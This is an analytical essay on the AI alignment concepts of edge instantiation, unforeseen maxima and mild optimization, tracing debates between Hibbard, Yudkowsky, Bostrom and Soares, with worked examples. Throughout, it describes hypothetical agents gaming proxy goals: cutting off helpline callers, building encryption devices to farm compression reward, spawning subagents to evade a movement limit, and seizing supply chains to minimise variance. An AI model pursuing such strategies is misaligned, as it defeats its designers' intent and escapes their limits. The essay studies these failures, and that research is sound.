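# Edge instantiation, unforeseen maxima and the case for mild optimization

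## Background: maximizing a stand-in goal, and the early examples, 2001 to 2014

Edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima are two problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial agents pursue what their designers want. Both arise when an agent searches for the option that scores highest on a goal people have specified. An unforeseen maximum is an option the designers never considered, which outscores the one they had in mind but gives them far less of what they wanted. Edge instantiation is the claimed tendency of the highest-scoring option to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where it looks bizarre to people. One proposed response is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the highest possible score.

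The terms "edge instantiation" and "unforeseen maximum" come from Arbital, a reference site for which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote pages on alignment in 2015 and 2016. Yudkowsky and others had already argued about the underlying worry for more than a decade, mostly through short imagined cases, several of which involved smiling.

### Scores, options and maximizers

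In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Bill Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C).

An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it works with expected utility. For each outcome that an action might produce, it multiplies the outcome's number by its probability, and then it adds up the products:

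E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over the outcomes o that action a might produce.

An agent's option space is the set of actions, or whole policies, that it can choose from. A maximizer is an agent that picks the option in that set with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the manager of a telephone helpline wants software to run it. She cares about how many callers get their problem solved, which is the true value, V. Solved problems are hard to count, so she gives the software a proxy, U, the number of calls closed per day. She has two plans in mind. Training the staff would certainly lead to 60 closed calls and 50 solved problems a day. A new telephone system has an even chance of working, with 100 calls closed and 80 problems solved, or failing, with 40 closed and 30 solved. The software can also cut every caller off after ten seconds, an option she has not thought of.

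| Option | Expected calls closed (U) | Expected problems solved (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Train the staff | 60 | 50 |
| Install the new system | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 |
| Cut callers off | 900 | 0 |

The proxy correctly ranks the two plans the manager considered, because the new system scores higher on both U and V. A U-maximizer that chooses among all three options cuts the callers off.

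Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal when people optimize for the measure. For example, the number of support calls closed is a fair sign of how many problems the staff have solved, until someone tries to close as many calls as possible.

The manager's measure was reasonable, and it ranked her own plans correctly. It failed because the available options included one she had not considered, shown in the third row. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar point in 1984, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) quote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*: the greater the range of methods we leave to our servants, the more we expose ourselves to accidents.

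### Hibbard's smiles and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

The most famous example in this literature started as a proposal for making AI safe. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, asked how people could live safely alongside much more intelligent machines. He rejected written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought rules were always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He wanted to give machines something like emotions. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, as the signal that reinforces or discourages behaviour. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future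 happiness, and those predictions would be part of the signal.

Hibbard treated facial expressions as one kind of evidence for happiness among several, rather than proposing to reward a machine for smiles as such, and he wanted predicted health and wealth to count as well. He also identified a bad maximum himself, warning that a machine that maximized average human happiness might be reinforced for behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love for her children, in which each child matters separately.

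Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He and Hibbard argued about the proposal on SL4, a mailing list for discussion of superhuman AI, and the smile example can be dated fairly closely from the archived messages. In December, Hibbard (2002) restated his idea in *Re: FAI and SSSM* as reinforcement by human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a mind able to rewrite itself would delete its reinforcement system, since that system could only get in the way of its current goals. By 10 May 2003 his objection had shifted to the content of the goal. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that the scary part was somebody getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI did not do what its makers expected.

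On 29 May 2003 he gave a concrete example of that fear. If experts in human behaviour taught an AI to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its goal was to produce that happiness, it could meet the goal with a euphoria drug or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins.

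Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and that such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. In his account, a baby starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich set of values about its mother. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered to him, but his model of the world never suggested replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any concrete definition of values. That seems right, and Yudkowsky would probably have agreed.

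Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, current as of May 2004, gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up with a utility function satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He did not mention Hibbard there. In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in which he quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether the kind of AI it described would leave the galaxy tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

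In *Re: Two draft papers* (5 June 2006), Hibbard objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. He asked Yudkowsky not to assume a poor implementation. He also pointed to his newer design from 2004, in which one set of learning processes keeps updating a model of who is human and what makes them happy, checking it against the agreement of the people it currently recognizes, while another set learns how to act. In a separate note, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the smiley-face story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a drawing from a face.

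Yudkowsky (2006), answering on 6 June under the same heading, did not dispute that a superintelligence could tell the difference. His argument was about how the system acquires its goal. During training the young system cannot fill space with molecular faces, so nobody corrects it for doing so, and the training examples leave open how the learned criterion will treat such a case. Once the system is powerful enough to make the faces, correction comes too late, because the enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs people's frowns. He compared this with an often-told story about a US Army neural network that was meant to recognize tanks but learned to recognize cloudy days. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs, and would look foolish only by comparison with what the programmers had in mind. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote,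 so it does not get to look the code over and return it if something seems wrong.

Hibbard (2006), replying on 7 June, said that Yudkowsky had relied on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. This was a fair comment on the evidence, since Yudkowsky had only an anecdote and an analogy, though neither man had an algorithm or an experiment. But Hibbard's replies mostly defended the accuracy of the recognizer, which is a separate issue from the content of the goal. Yudkowsky raised the same kind of objection to the 2004 design as he had before. If people's agreement confirms the definition of happiness, he argued, tiny speakers chirping approval might do so as well.

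Six years later Hibbard gave up the proposal, though not for Yudkowsky's reason. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concluded that an AI of this kind would maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He credited the general problem to the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still held that the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it moot. I think the case he conceded is a better example than the one he rejected, because the AI correctly recognizes the modified people as human and satisfied, and still produces an outcome that Hibbard neither meant nor wanted.

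In his 2015 book, Hibbard proposed a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time, so that an AI gains nothing by changing what people approve of. He called the problem "corrupting the reward generator" and noted that Nick Bostrom had another name for it.

### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, called it perverse instantiation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains the term as an AI reaching the goal it was given, but in a way that goes against what its programmers meant. Bostrom's main example is again about smiling. Programmers give a superintelligent AI the goal of making people smile, imagining that it will tell jokes. As the philosopher John Danaher recounts on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies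 (IEET), the AI could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile.

The natural response is to fix the wording, and Bostrom works through a few such fixes. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each fix rules out only the trick the programmers have just noticed, and the AI picks the highest-scoring option that remains. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy", because when a bad option is penalized, the next one down the ranking is often very similar.

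More careful wording does not obviously help either, since the same problem arises with goals that philosophers have spent centuries refining. Muehlhauser and Helm, both then at MIRI, considered several. An AI that maximizes pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running one pleasant experience in a loop. One that minimizes suffering might find a way to kill everyone painlessly. One told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground than to build a world that satisfies their current desires.

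These are still thought experiments, and their authors may have imagined something horrible and merely assumed that it would score highest. That assumption is plausible for the electrodes. In other cases, such as the exact form of the tiny minds, Muehlhauser and Helm themselves say that they cannot predict what the machine would do.

### What the examples take for granted

All of these cases require a very capable agent. A weak one cannot freeze the faces of a whole population, so its best available option may well be to tell jokes. The reading notes *Superintelligence 12* list perverse instantiation among Bostrom's "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction, and remark that such a failure requires enough earlier success to build an agent of unprecedented competence. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence about a strong one with the same goal, which was the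 point of Yudkowsky's remark about the mannequins.

The smile examples also assume, without argument, that people could not change the agent's goal after starting it. If the helpline manager can switch the software off on the first afternoon and write a better measure, she loses only an afternoon. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the assumption with a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. In one story, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. Their genie asks for a set of moral principles, enforces them throughout the universe, and never takes them back. How closely real systems would resemble it depends on whether people could still correct a powerful agent after starting it.

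The genie is also literal. It acts only on the specification it receives and has no separate wish to do what the person meant. Hibbard observes that most people told to "maximize profits" will balance that instruction against norms such as not killing and not stealing. The examples assume that an AI will not, unless somebody has put those norms into its goal.

### Understanding an intention and acting on it

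The most common objection is to the last assumption. It holds that a system clever enough to rearrange the world must understand people very well, and so must know that nobody who asked for smiles wanted paralysed faces. This is roughly Hibbard's complaint about contradictory assumptions, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about what the system would know.

The standard reply is that an AI can know what its programmers meant without that changing its goal. Bostrom's AI may well understand that the programmers did not mean electrodes. But its goal is to make people happy as the code defines happiness, and what the programmers meant matters to it only where knowing this helps it reach that goal. Hibbard's 2001 image of a lawyer looking for loopholes illustrates the point well, because such a lawyer usually knows what the legislators intended and needs to know this to find them.

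Yudkowsky was once more hopeful himself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky wrote that the story has force because everyone in the audience can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the judgement they were using might need no special compromises in its design. By 2006 he was telling Hibbard that it was a mistake to judge how stupid a system is by how far its aims are from one's own, and that he too had "lingered" in that mistake for some years.

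The reply rests on a general premise, the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, and Muehlhauser and Helm use the word in the same sense. They draw a conclusion that bears directly on mild optimization, namely that a machine's great skill at making paperclips is no reason to expect it to feel at some point that it has made enough.

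Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical systems. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the wider argument for existential risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the skill of reaching given goals, while general intelligence would include the ability to reflect on the goals themselves. If superintelligence is general in their sense, it is less clear that it would keep pursuing a senseless aim. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that the standard argument still holds after a careful analysis of the concepts.

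The thesis is a claim about what is possible. If true, it refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it does not show that designers will fail to build a system that cares about their intentions. Hibbard could have accepted it and still believed that his training method would produce the right goal.

In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky tried to make the intention itself the goal. In the paper's opening illustration, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who wants to help Fred should go by what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do the same for humanity, acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree. He acknowledged that the procedure for working this out was, for the time being, "something complicated". Designers still have to specify whatever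 procedure they choose, and an error in it would be another gap between U and V.

### MIRI and Arbital

Many of the proposals about limiting optimization came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and the people around them. Yudkowsky set out the two failures more formally on Arbital, a website that was meant as a successor to Wikipedia and closed to further development in 2017. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages there, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains.

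## The unforeseen maximum and edge instantiation, 2014 to 2016

Arbital turned the stories about smiles into two general claims, one about what designers fail to think of and the other about where the highest-scoring options lie. Nate Soares of MIRI made much the same case in a technical report, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced on 29 January as the last of six papers on the institute's research agenda. A workshop on AI and ethics accepted a revised version in 2016.

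### Options the designer did not consider

Arbital's schema for an unforeseen maximum compares Π_N, the set of policies the programmer thinks about, with Π_M, the set of policies the agent will search.

1. The programmer estimates the expected score on U of each policy in Π_N and finds that π₁ comes top. She concludes that a U-maximizer will probably do π₁.
2. She also judges that π₁ would be good by her own standard, V, so she decides that building a U-maximizer is a great idea.
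3. The agent searches Π_M, which contains π₁ but also an attainable policy, π₀, that she never considered. π₀ scores higher on U and much lower on V.

In symbols, where argmax means the option with the highest value and ≪ means "much less than":

argmax of E[U | π] over Π_N = π₁

argmax of E[U | π] over Π_M = π₀

E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

The programmer's reasoning about Π_N is correct, as the helpline manager's was. Her mistake is to assume that the agent will choose the best policy she has thought of. Because Π_M contains π₁, widening the search from Π_N to Π_M cannot lower the highest available U score, but the V score of the chosen policy may still fall because the agent does not rank its options by V.

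The last line of the schema is essential because a plan that the designers missed may be better than any they considered. Soares (2015) observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that the ability to find such plans is what would make a superintelligent machine useful. If the agent discovers a harmless cure that no doctor had imagined, the first two lines hold and the third does not.

Arbital applies almost the same schema to testing. In a "context disaster", the smaller set contains the options an AI has during development, and the larger set contains those it has after it becomes more capable. This generalizes Yudkowsky's remark about the mannequins, with π₀ as the option the system could not reach during development.

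### Schmidhuber's compression goal

Arbital's worked example is a real proposal that Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, made in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He proposed that an AI should try to maximize its gains over time from compressing its sensory data, and he considered this the best and most moral goal to give it. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the data can be rebuilt. For example, an agent that has recorded a thousand sunrises can store them in less space once it works out how the earth turns, and the space it saves is its gain. Schmidhuber thought this goal would motivate an AI to do science and create art.

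He had already published a version of the idea in 2007. In a passage that Soares quotes, he wrote that the agent should look for "previously unknown / unpredictable but quickly learnable algorithmic regularity or compressibility".

In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested a different way to score well. The agent could build a device that generates a random secret key, encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with it, shows the agent the encrypted stream, and then reveals the key.

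An example with invented numbers shows why this would score so highly. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. An agent that lacks the key and cannot break the cipher sees what looks like noise, and needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with a short note giving the cipher, the key and the fact that the message was a million zeros. If the note takes 5,000 bits, the agent has gained about 995,000 bits. The device can then repeat this with a new key, as fast as the hardware allows. The key has to be new to the agent each time, because an agent that already knew it could compress the stream immediately and would gain nothing.

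In the schema, π₁ is "do art and science" and π₀ is the encryption device. U is very high at π₀, but V is close to zero because the agent has learned only that some zeros had been encrypted.

This is a better example than the smiley faces in one respect, because an ordinary computer could run the device, so even a fairly modest agent could choose π₀. Soares says that an agent with Schmidhuber's goal is much more likely to build such devices than to pursue anything like human creativity. This seems right for a maximizer, unless art and science can produce compressible data faster than a machine designed for the purpose.

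Schmidhuber's oversight is much weaker evidence about how often designers make such mistakes. Arbital's psychological explanation for it, called "missing the weird alternative", is that people looking for ways to achieve a goal search for ways they would like, so an option that is both odd and worthless tends not to occur to them. This is plausible, but the support for it is anecdotal.

Arbital also proposes an "apple pie problem", in which some people may struggle to accept a criticism like Yudkowsky's because they are attached to a noble goal and want it to be a complete specification for an AI. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to test, and it gives critics an easy way to dismiss anyone who disagrees.

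### Russell's observation and the arithmetic of smiles

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* adds to the schema the hypothesis that π₀ will usually be an extreme option. It proposes that most utility functions people might write down or teach have their maximum at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from a human perspective. It also proposes that the problem would return after most simple attempts to fix it, but does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

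This is a stronger claim than saying that instructions are ambiguous. "Smile" covers many things, so an agent that picked one at random would sometimes surprise its designers. Arbital argues that a maximizer instead picks the highest-scoring kind of smile, and that this kind is systematically unusual.

The argument draws on a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

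If an agent has 1,000 kg of matter and a goal that counts smiles, the number of smiles it can make is 1,000 kg divided by the mass of each smiling thing.

| Mass of each smiling thing | Smiles from 1,000 kg |
|---|---|
| 70 kg (an adult) | 14 |
| 1 kg | 1,000 |
| 1 g | 1,000,000 |
| 1 microgram | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Size is not part of the goal, but the agent shrinks the smiles as far as it can, because dividing their size by ten multiplies their number by ten. It stops only at the smallest object that still counts as a smile.

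Size goes to an extreme because it competes with the count for a fixed stock of matter. Colour is also absent from the goal, but if every colour takes the same resources to produce, the agent has no reason to prefer any colour, including an extreme one. Russell claimed only that unconstrained variables "often" go to extremes, which allows for such cases. Arbital overstates his remark by restating it as a tendency to set *all* unconstrained aspects of a solution to extreme values. A designer who cares about colour still has a problem, because she will get whatever colour happens to come out.

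Soares describes the same situation as a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience falls in a small region of this space, where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. The number is highest when the objects are very small, and the smallest objects that can imitate emotion have little moral worth.

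The designer could require each smiling thing to weigh at least 50 kg. The maximum would then move to the new limit, and the agent would make 20 things weighing exactly 50 kg each. That size is harmless, but the goal still omits moral worth, so the agent could make mannequins, which smile all day and need no food, instead of people. Soares argues against adding such rules until the designer can't think of any more bad options, because the system would still be searching for outcomes that people regard as bad. He thinks building such a system is imprudent even if the designer expects the search to find nothing.

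He also states in a footnote that Hibbard had since acknowledged this flaw, although the one Hibbard conceded in 2012 was different.

### The vertex argument and its limits

Soares supports the claim about extremes with an analogy from linear programming, a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan when each extra unit of an activity adds the same amount to the score and uses the same amount of each resource. The limits on resources mark out a flat-sided region called a polytope, whose corners are called vertices. If the region is bounded, at least one vertex has the highest possible score.

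A linear objective rises at a steady rate in some direction, so an agent inside the region can improve its score by moving that way until it reaches a wall. It can then move along the wall in whichever direction still improves the score until it reaches a corner. Montana State University's *Linear Programming (Intro)* mentions the one exception, a constant objective, for which interior points tie with the corners.

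Slides from Brown University (2024) give an example. A studio sells copies of two paintings, the first for $30 and the second for $20. Each copy of the first needs 4 units of blue paint, 1 of green and 1 of red. Each copy of the second needs 2 of blue, 2 of green and 1 of red. The studio has 16 units of blue, 8 of green and 5 of red. The best plan is to make three copies of the first painting and two of the second, which brings in $130 and uses up all the blue and red.

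That plan is a vertex, and so an extreme point in the mathematical sense, but it is not strange or harmful. The theorem guarantees only that the best plan reaches some of the limits, and a limit can be as ordinary as the amount of red paint available.

The theorem also covers only linear problems. The first version of *The Value Learning Problem* blurred this by using "tends to" both for the claim that the maximum in linear programming occurs on a vertex and for the much less certain claim that the optimal solution to a goal lies on an edge of the space of possibilities. A commenter in the paper's online discussion replied that the first claim was a theorem and needed no hedge. The revised paper calls it a theorem and says that the second claim is true "for intuitively similar reasons". The commenter was right to object, because the new wording makes it clear that the general claim rests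 on an analogy.

Another commenter noted that when several points tie for the highest score, the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner, always returns a corner, whereas interior-point algorithms return the middle of the tied area. So even in the linear case, an agent's search method can affect how extreme its choice is.

With a non-linear objective, the maximum may be far from any edge. Suppose a baker can add between 0 and 10 spoonfuls of sugar to a cake, and x spoonfuls score 10x − x². Zero and ten spoonfuls both score 0, and the best cake, with five, scores 25. This objective is concave, meaning that each extra spoonful adds less than the one before. Past five spoonfuls, the score falls. A concave objective can still have its maximum at an edge, as it does here if the baker has only three spoonfuls and the best cake uses all of them.

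Diminishing returns also favour balance between several goods. If a school divides ten hours a week between mathematics (x hours) and reading (y hours) and scores the timetable as √x + √y, five hours of each scores 4.47, while ten hours of either scores 3.16. The even split is the best timetable. It uses every available hour, but it is not a vertex and would not seem odd to a parent.

Suppose the objective leaves out reading, so that U = √x. A maximizer then gives all ten hours to mathematics despite the diminishing returns, because the tenth hour still adds 0.16 to the score and reading adds nothing. So concavity encourages balance only among the things an objective includes. Russell's point about omitted variables therefore still holds even where the vertex argument fails, provided that the omitted variable competes with the others for something scarce.

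How much this matters depends on V. If the school's real goal is √x + √y, the mathematics-only timetable reduces V from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of about 30 percent. If instead each subject is of little use without the other, so that V is x × y, the same timetable reduces V from 25 to zero.

### Aiming at an ordinary number

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, considers whether Russell's remark still applies when a designer tries to avoid extremes by giving an agent an ordinary target instead of something to maximize. In its example, an AI makes widgets. Conventional production yields 10, efficient production 15, and dominating the world's widget industry 10,000. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible gains a great deal from taking control of the world, while an AI that wants exactly 15 seems to need only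 an efficient factory.

But the world is uncertain, and random events will raise or lower production. Suppose the agent's utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected utility under a policy π is then:

E[U | π] = −Var(v | π) − (E[v | π] − 15)²

The second term depends on how far average production is from 15, and ordinary good management can reduce it to zero. The first term is the variance, which measures how much production fluctuates around its average. If a factory makes 14 widgets half the time and 16 the other half, its variance is 1 and the agent's expected utility is −1. If the agent adds enough spare capacity to keep production between 14.9 and 15.1, its expected utility is at least −0.01. It can get even closer to the maximum of zero by taking control of its supply chain and removing people who might interfere. Other utility functions that peak smoothly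 at 15 have the same effect because they also penalize fluctuation near the peak.

The maximum can therefore be ordinary in the number of widgets but extreme in the variance. This makes the counterexample of the interior peak less reassuring than it looks, at least for an agent that acts under uncertainty. Once production is almost steady, the agent can gain at most 0.01 by doing anything further, and even a small penalty for drastic measures would outweigh that. But this utility function contains no such penalty, and a maximizer will take any gain, however small.

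### What the conclusion depends on

The school example suggests that the argument needs several premises besides an agent that maximizes. U must leave out something people care about, and that thing must need resources that could also be used to raise U. V must fall sharply when the thing runs out, and the agent must have enough options to use it up. Arbital explicitly names two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the complexity of value, and relies on the others in its arguments.

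Complexity of value is the claim that no short formula captures everything people care about. Arbital compares the search for a simple U that leads to good outcomes with the search for a 1,000-byte program that approximately reproduces the text of *Hamlet*. Algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of data, gives no reason to expect such a program. If V is this complex, a simple U must omit part of it.

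This does not prove that maximizing a simple U leads somewhere bad. √x + √y is a simple formula, and the school might be content with the result even if its true goals were much more complicated. The argument also depends on the premise that value is fragile. Soares, who takes the idea from Yudkowsky, says that failing on a single dimension, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the available value. He assumes this, saying that arguing for it is beyond the scope of his paper. That is a large assumption, because without it the outcome might be only disappointing rather than catastrophic.

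In the discussion of his paper, one commenter suggested using life expectancy, adjusted for disability, as a rough utility function. He argued that it is easier to measure than happiness and predicts fairly well which societies people would choose to be born into. Another answered that good things are correlated at present, but someone maximizing life expectancy could find many ways to make lives longer and worse. He thought every simple measure has a perverse optimum, since simplicity "necessarily cuts out complexity that we don't want to lose".

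The first commenter replied that among all utility functions below a given complexity, one must correlate best with the true one. The second commenter thought correlation was the wrong test. He suggested a "perversity measure", which would find the worst option under the complex function among all those that are optimal under the simple one. He added that anyone who could calculate this would already have the complex function and might as well use it.

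The second commenter has the stronger argument. A high correlation across existing societies, like the helpline manager's correct ranking of her own two plans, is weak evidence about the single option at which U is highest. But his claim that *every* simple measure has a perverse optimum depends on the premises above. For instance, it is hard to find one for the baker's sugar score if the agent can only add sugar.

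That exception depends on the size of the option space. An agent that can only arrange a school timetable can do no worse than the worst timetable, and the staff could list the possibilities and check them. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay to which Russell was responding, Lanier (2014) argued that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and that the algorithm controlling it matters little. He was probably wrong about the algorithm, since the same equipment can be safe under one objective and dangerous under another. But if an agent has weak actuators, many extreme options are missing from Π_M.

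Arbital considers agents without such limits. It argues that advanced agents search larger spaces than people can, so nobody should trust an attempt to imagine all the strategies that might satisfy a goal and confirm that the best one is safe. This seems right for a system with broad access to the world. It applies much less to a narrow one, and Arbital says the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents.

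Learning the goal from examples does not remove the premises either. Soares imagines training data that label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. If nobody thought to include an animatronic figure labelled as worthless, the simplest rule that fits the data might be that human-shaped things which claim to be happy are valuable. Even if the makers of a training set cover every relevant dimension they can think of, they may miss some. Arbital warns that a large, complicated, learned utility function can have its maximum somewhere unexpected.

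Researchers at MIRI also believed the problem was common in practice. In a research agenda on machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) discuss the goal of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. They write that naive attempts to formalize goals like this usually turn out, on inspection, to reward unintended behaviour. This judgement about proposals they had examined carries some weight, though people who look for flaws in an objective tend to find them.

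### Whether edge instantiation is a special case

Arbital classifies edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, and the unforeseen maximum as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. A commenter on the entry about unforeseen maxima suspected that they are instead a special case of edge instantiation, in which the extreme option scores much higher than the ones the programmers had in mind.

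An extreme maximum can be foreseen. Suppose the head teacher reads the objective U = √x before she starts the scheduling software, and sees that maximizing it will abolish reading lessons. She has now considered π₀, so the maximum is no longer unforeseen, but it is still at an edge and still bad. Anyone who has heard of the tiny smiley faces and still wants to maximize smiles is in the same position.

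For the opposite case, suppose an office manager asks her software to order the cheapest hot lunch for a staff meeting, expecting it to choose soup from the canteen. The software finds a nearby café that sells noodles in peanut sauce for slightly less, but one of the staff is severely allergic to peanuts. The manager did not foresee this option, which beats soup on U and is far worse on V. But noodles are an ordinary lunch, extreme only in being the cheapest, and every maximum is extreme on the quantity the agent maximizes. The software did not push the amount of peanut to its highest or lowest possible value, because peanuts had no systematic effect on the price.

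The one physical experiment that Soares discusses also fits the unforeseen maximum better than edge instantiation. Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its most successful candidates, to develop a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. On an abstract model of the circuit board with every feature that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator. On the real board, it produced a circuit that used the printed circuit tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The abstract model corresponds to Π_N and the real board to Π_M. The result was unforeseen and strange, but it is hard to name a variable that the algorithm drove to its limit. The experiment also shows that an unforeseen maximum does not require a powerful agent.

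By these tests the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Arbital's classification does follow from one of its own formulations, in which a designer has an intuitive outcome in mind and writes a function that sounds as if it would favour that outcome. If edge instantiation requires a designer who expected something else, then every case of it is a surprise. But whether most utility functions have their maxima at strange extremes does not depend on what anybody expected.

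The distinction affects what designers should do. If the problem is only that they lack imagination, they can ask more people to look for loopholes, or have a program search for high-scoring options before anyone acts on them. If most objectives have bad maxima at the extremes, closing one loophole will usually expose another. The edge claim would also help explain why designers are surprised so often, since they would be looking among normal options when the maximum is a strange one.

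Arbital lists three ways to avoid the problem, besides any that nobody has thought of yet. Designers could write a utility function that covers everything people care about, leaving no important variable free. They could build an agent that avoids having a large impact on anything people regard as important. Or they could build an agent whose optimization does not run to extremes at any stage. In a footnote, Soares describes this last kind of agent as a system that "doesn't push so hard in whatever direction it moves" and calls the idea a promising avenue for research. Such an agent could still misunderstand an ambiguous goal, and a policy that scores adequately on U may still be poor on V, but the agent would no longer search for the most extreme interpretation.

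## Thresholds and the call for mild optimization, 2011 to 2016

The simplest way to try to make an agent stop is to tell it how much is enough. Arbital applies this idea to the scene in Disney's cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice where Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In Arbital's version, the broomstick is an artificial agent whose designer wants it to pour in four buckets of water and shut down, but every goal she writes for it still allows the flood. Soares (2017) later used the same task as the first example in a Google talk on aligning AI with its operators' goals.

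### Four versions of the goal

The crudest version gives a higher score the more water touches the inside of the cauldron. Four thousand buckets therefore score higher than four, and the agent floods the room for the same reason that the helpline software cut off its callers.

Suppose the designer notices this and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, which is enough for four ten-litre buckets. The agent uses its allowance to build small subagents, which build others, and these flood the room. This is another example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The designer could also count whatever the subagents move, but then she needs a rule for which movements the agent is responsible for, and such a rule is close to a general measure of impact.

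Next she changes the utility function so that extra water earns nothing. It gives 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. No outcome can score more than 1, so the agent seems to have a goal that it can finish. But it maximizes expected utility, and when the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan is simply the probability that it succeeds:

E[U | π] = P(full | π) × 1 + P(not full | π) × 0 = P(full | π)

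Pouring four buckets and shutting down might succeed with a probability of 0.999. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or something removes the water, might raise the probability to 0.9999, so a maximizer builds the helpers.

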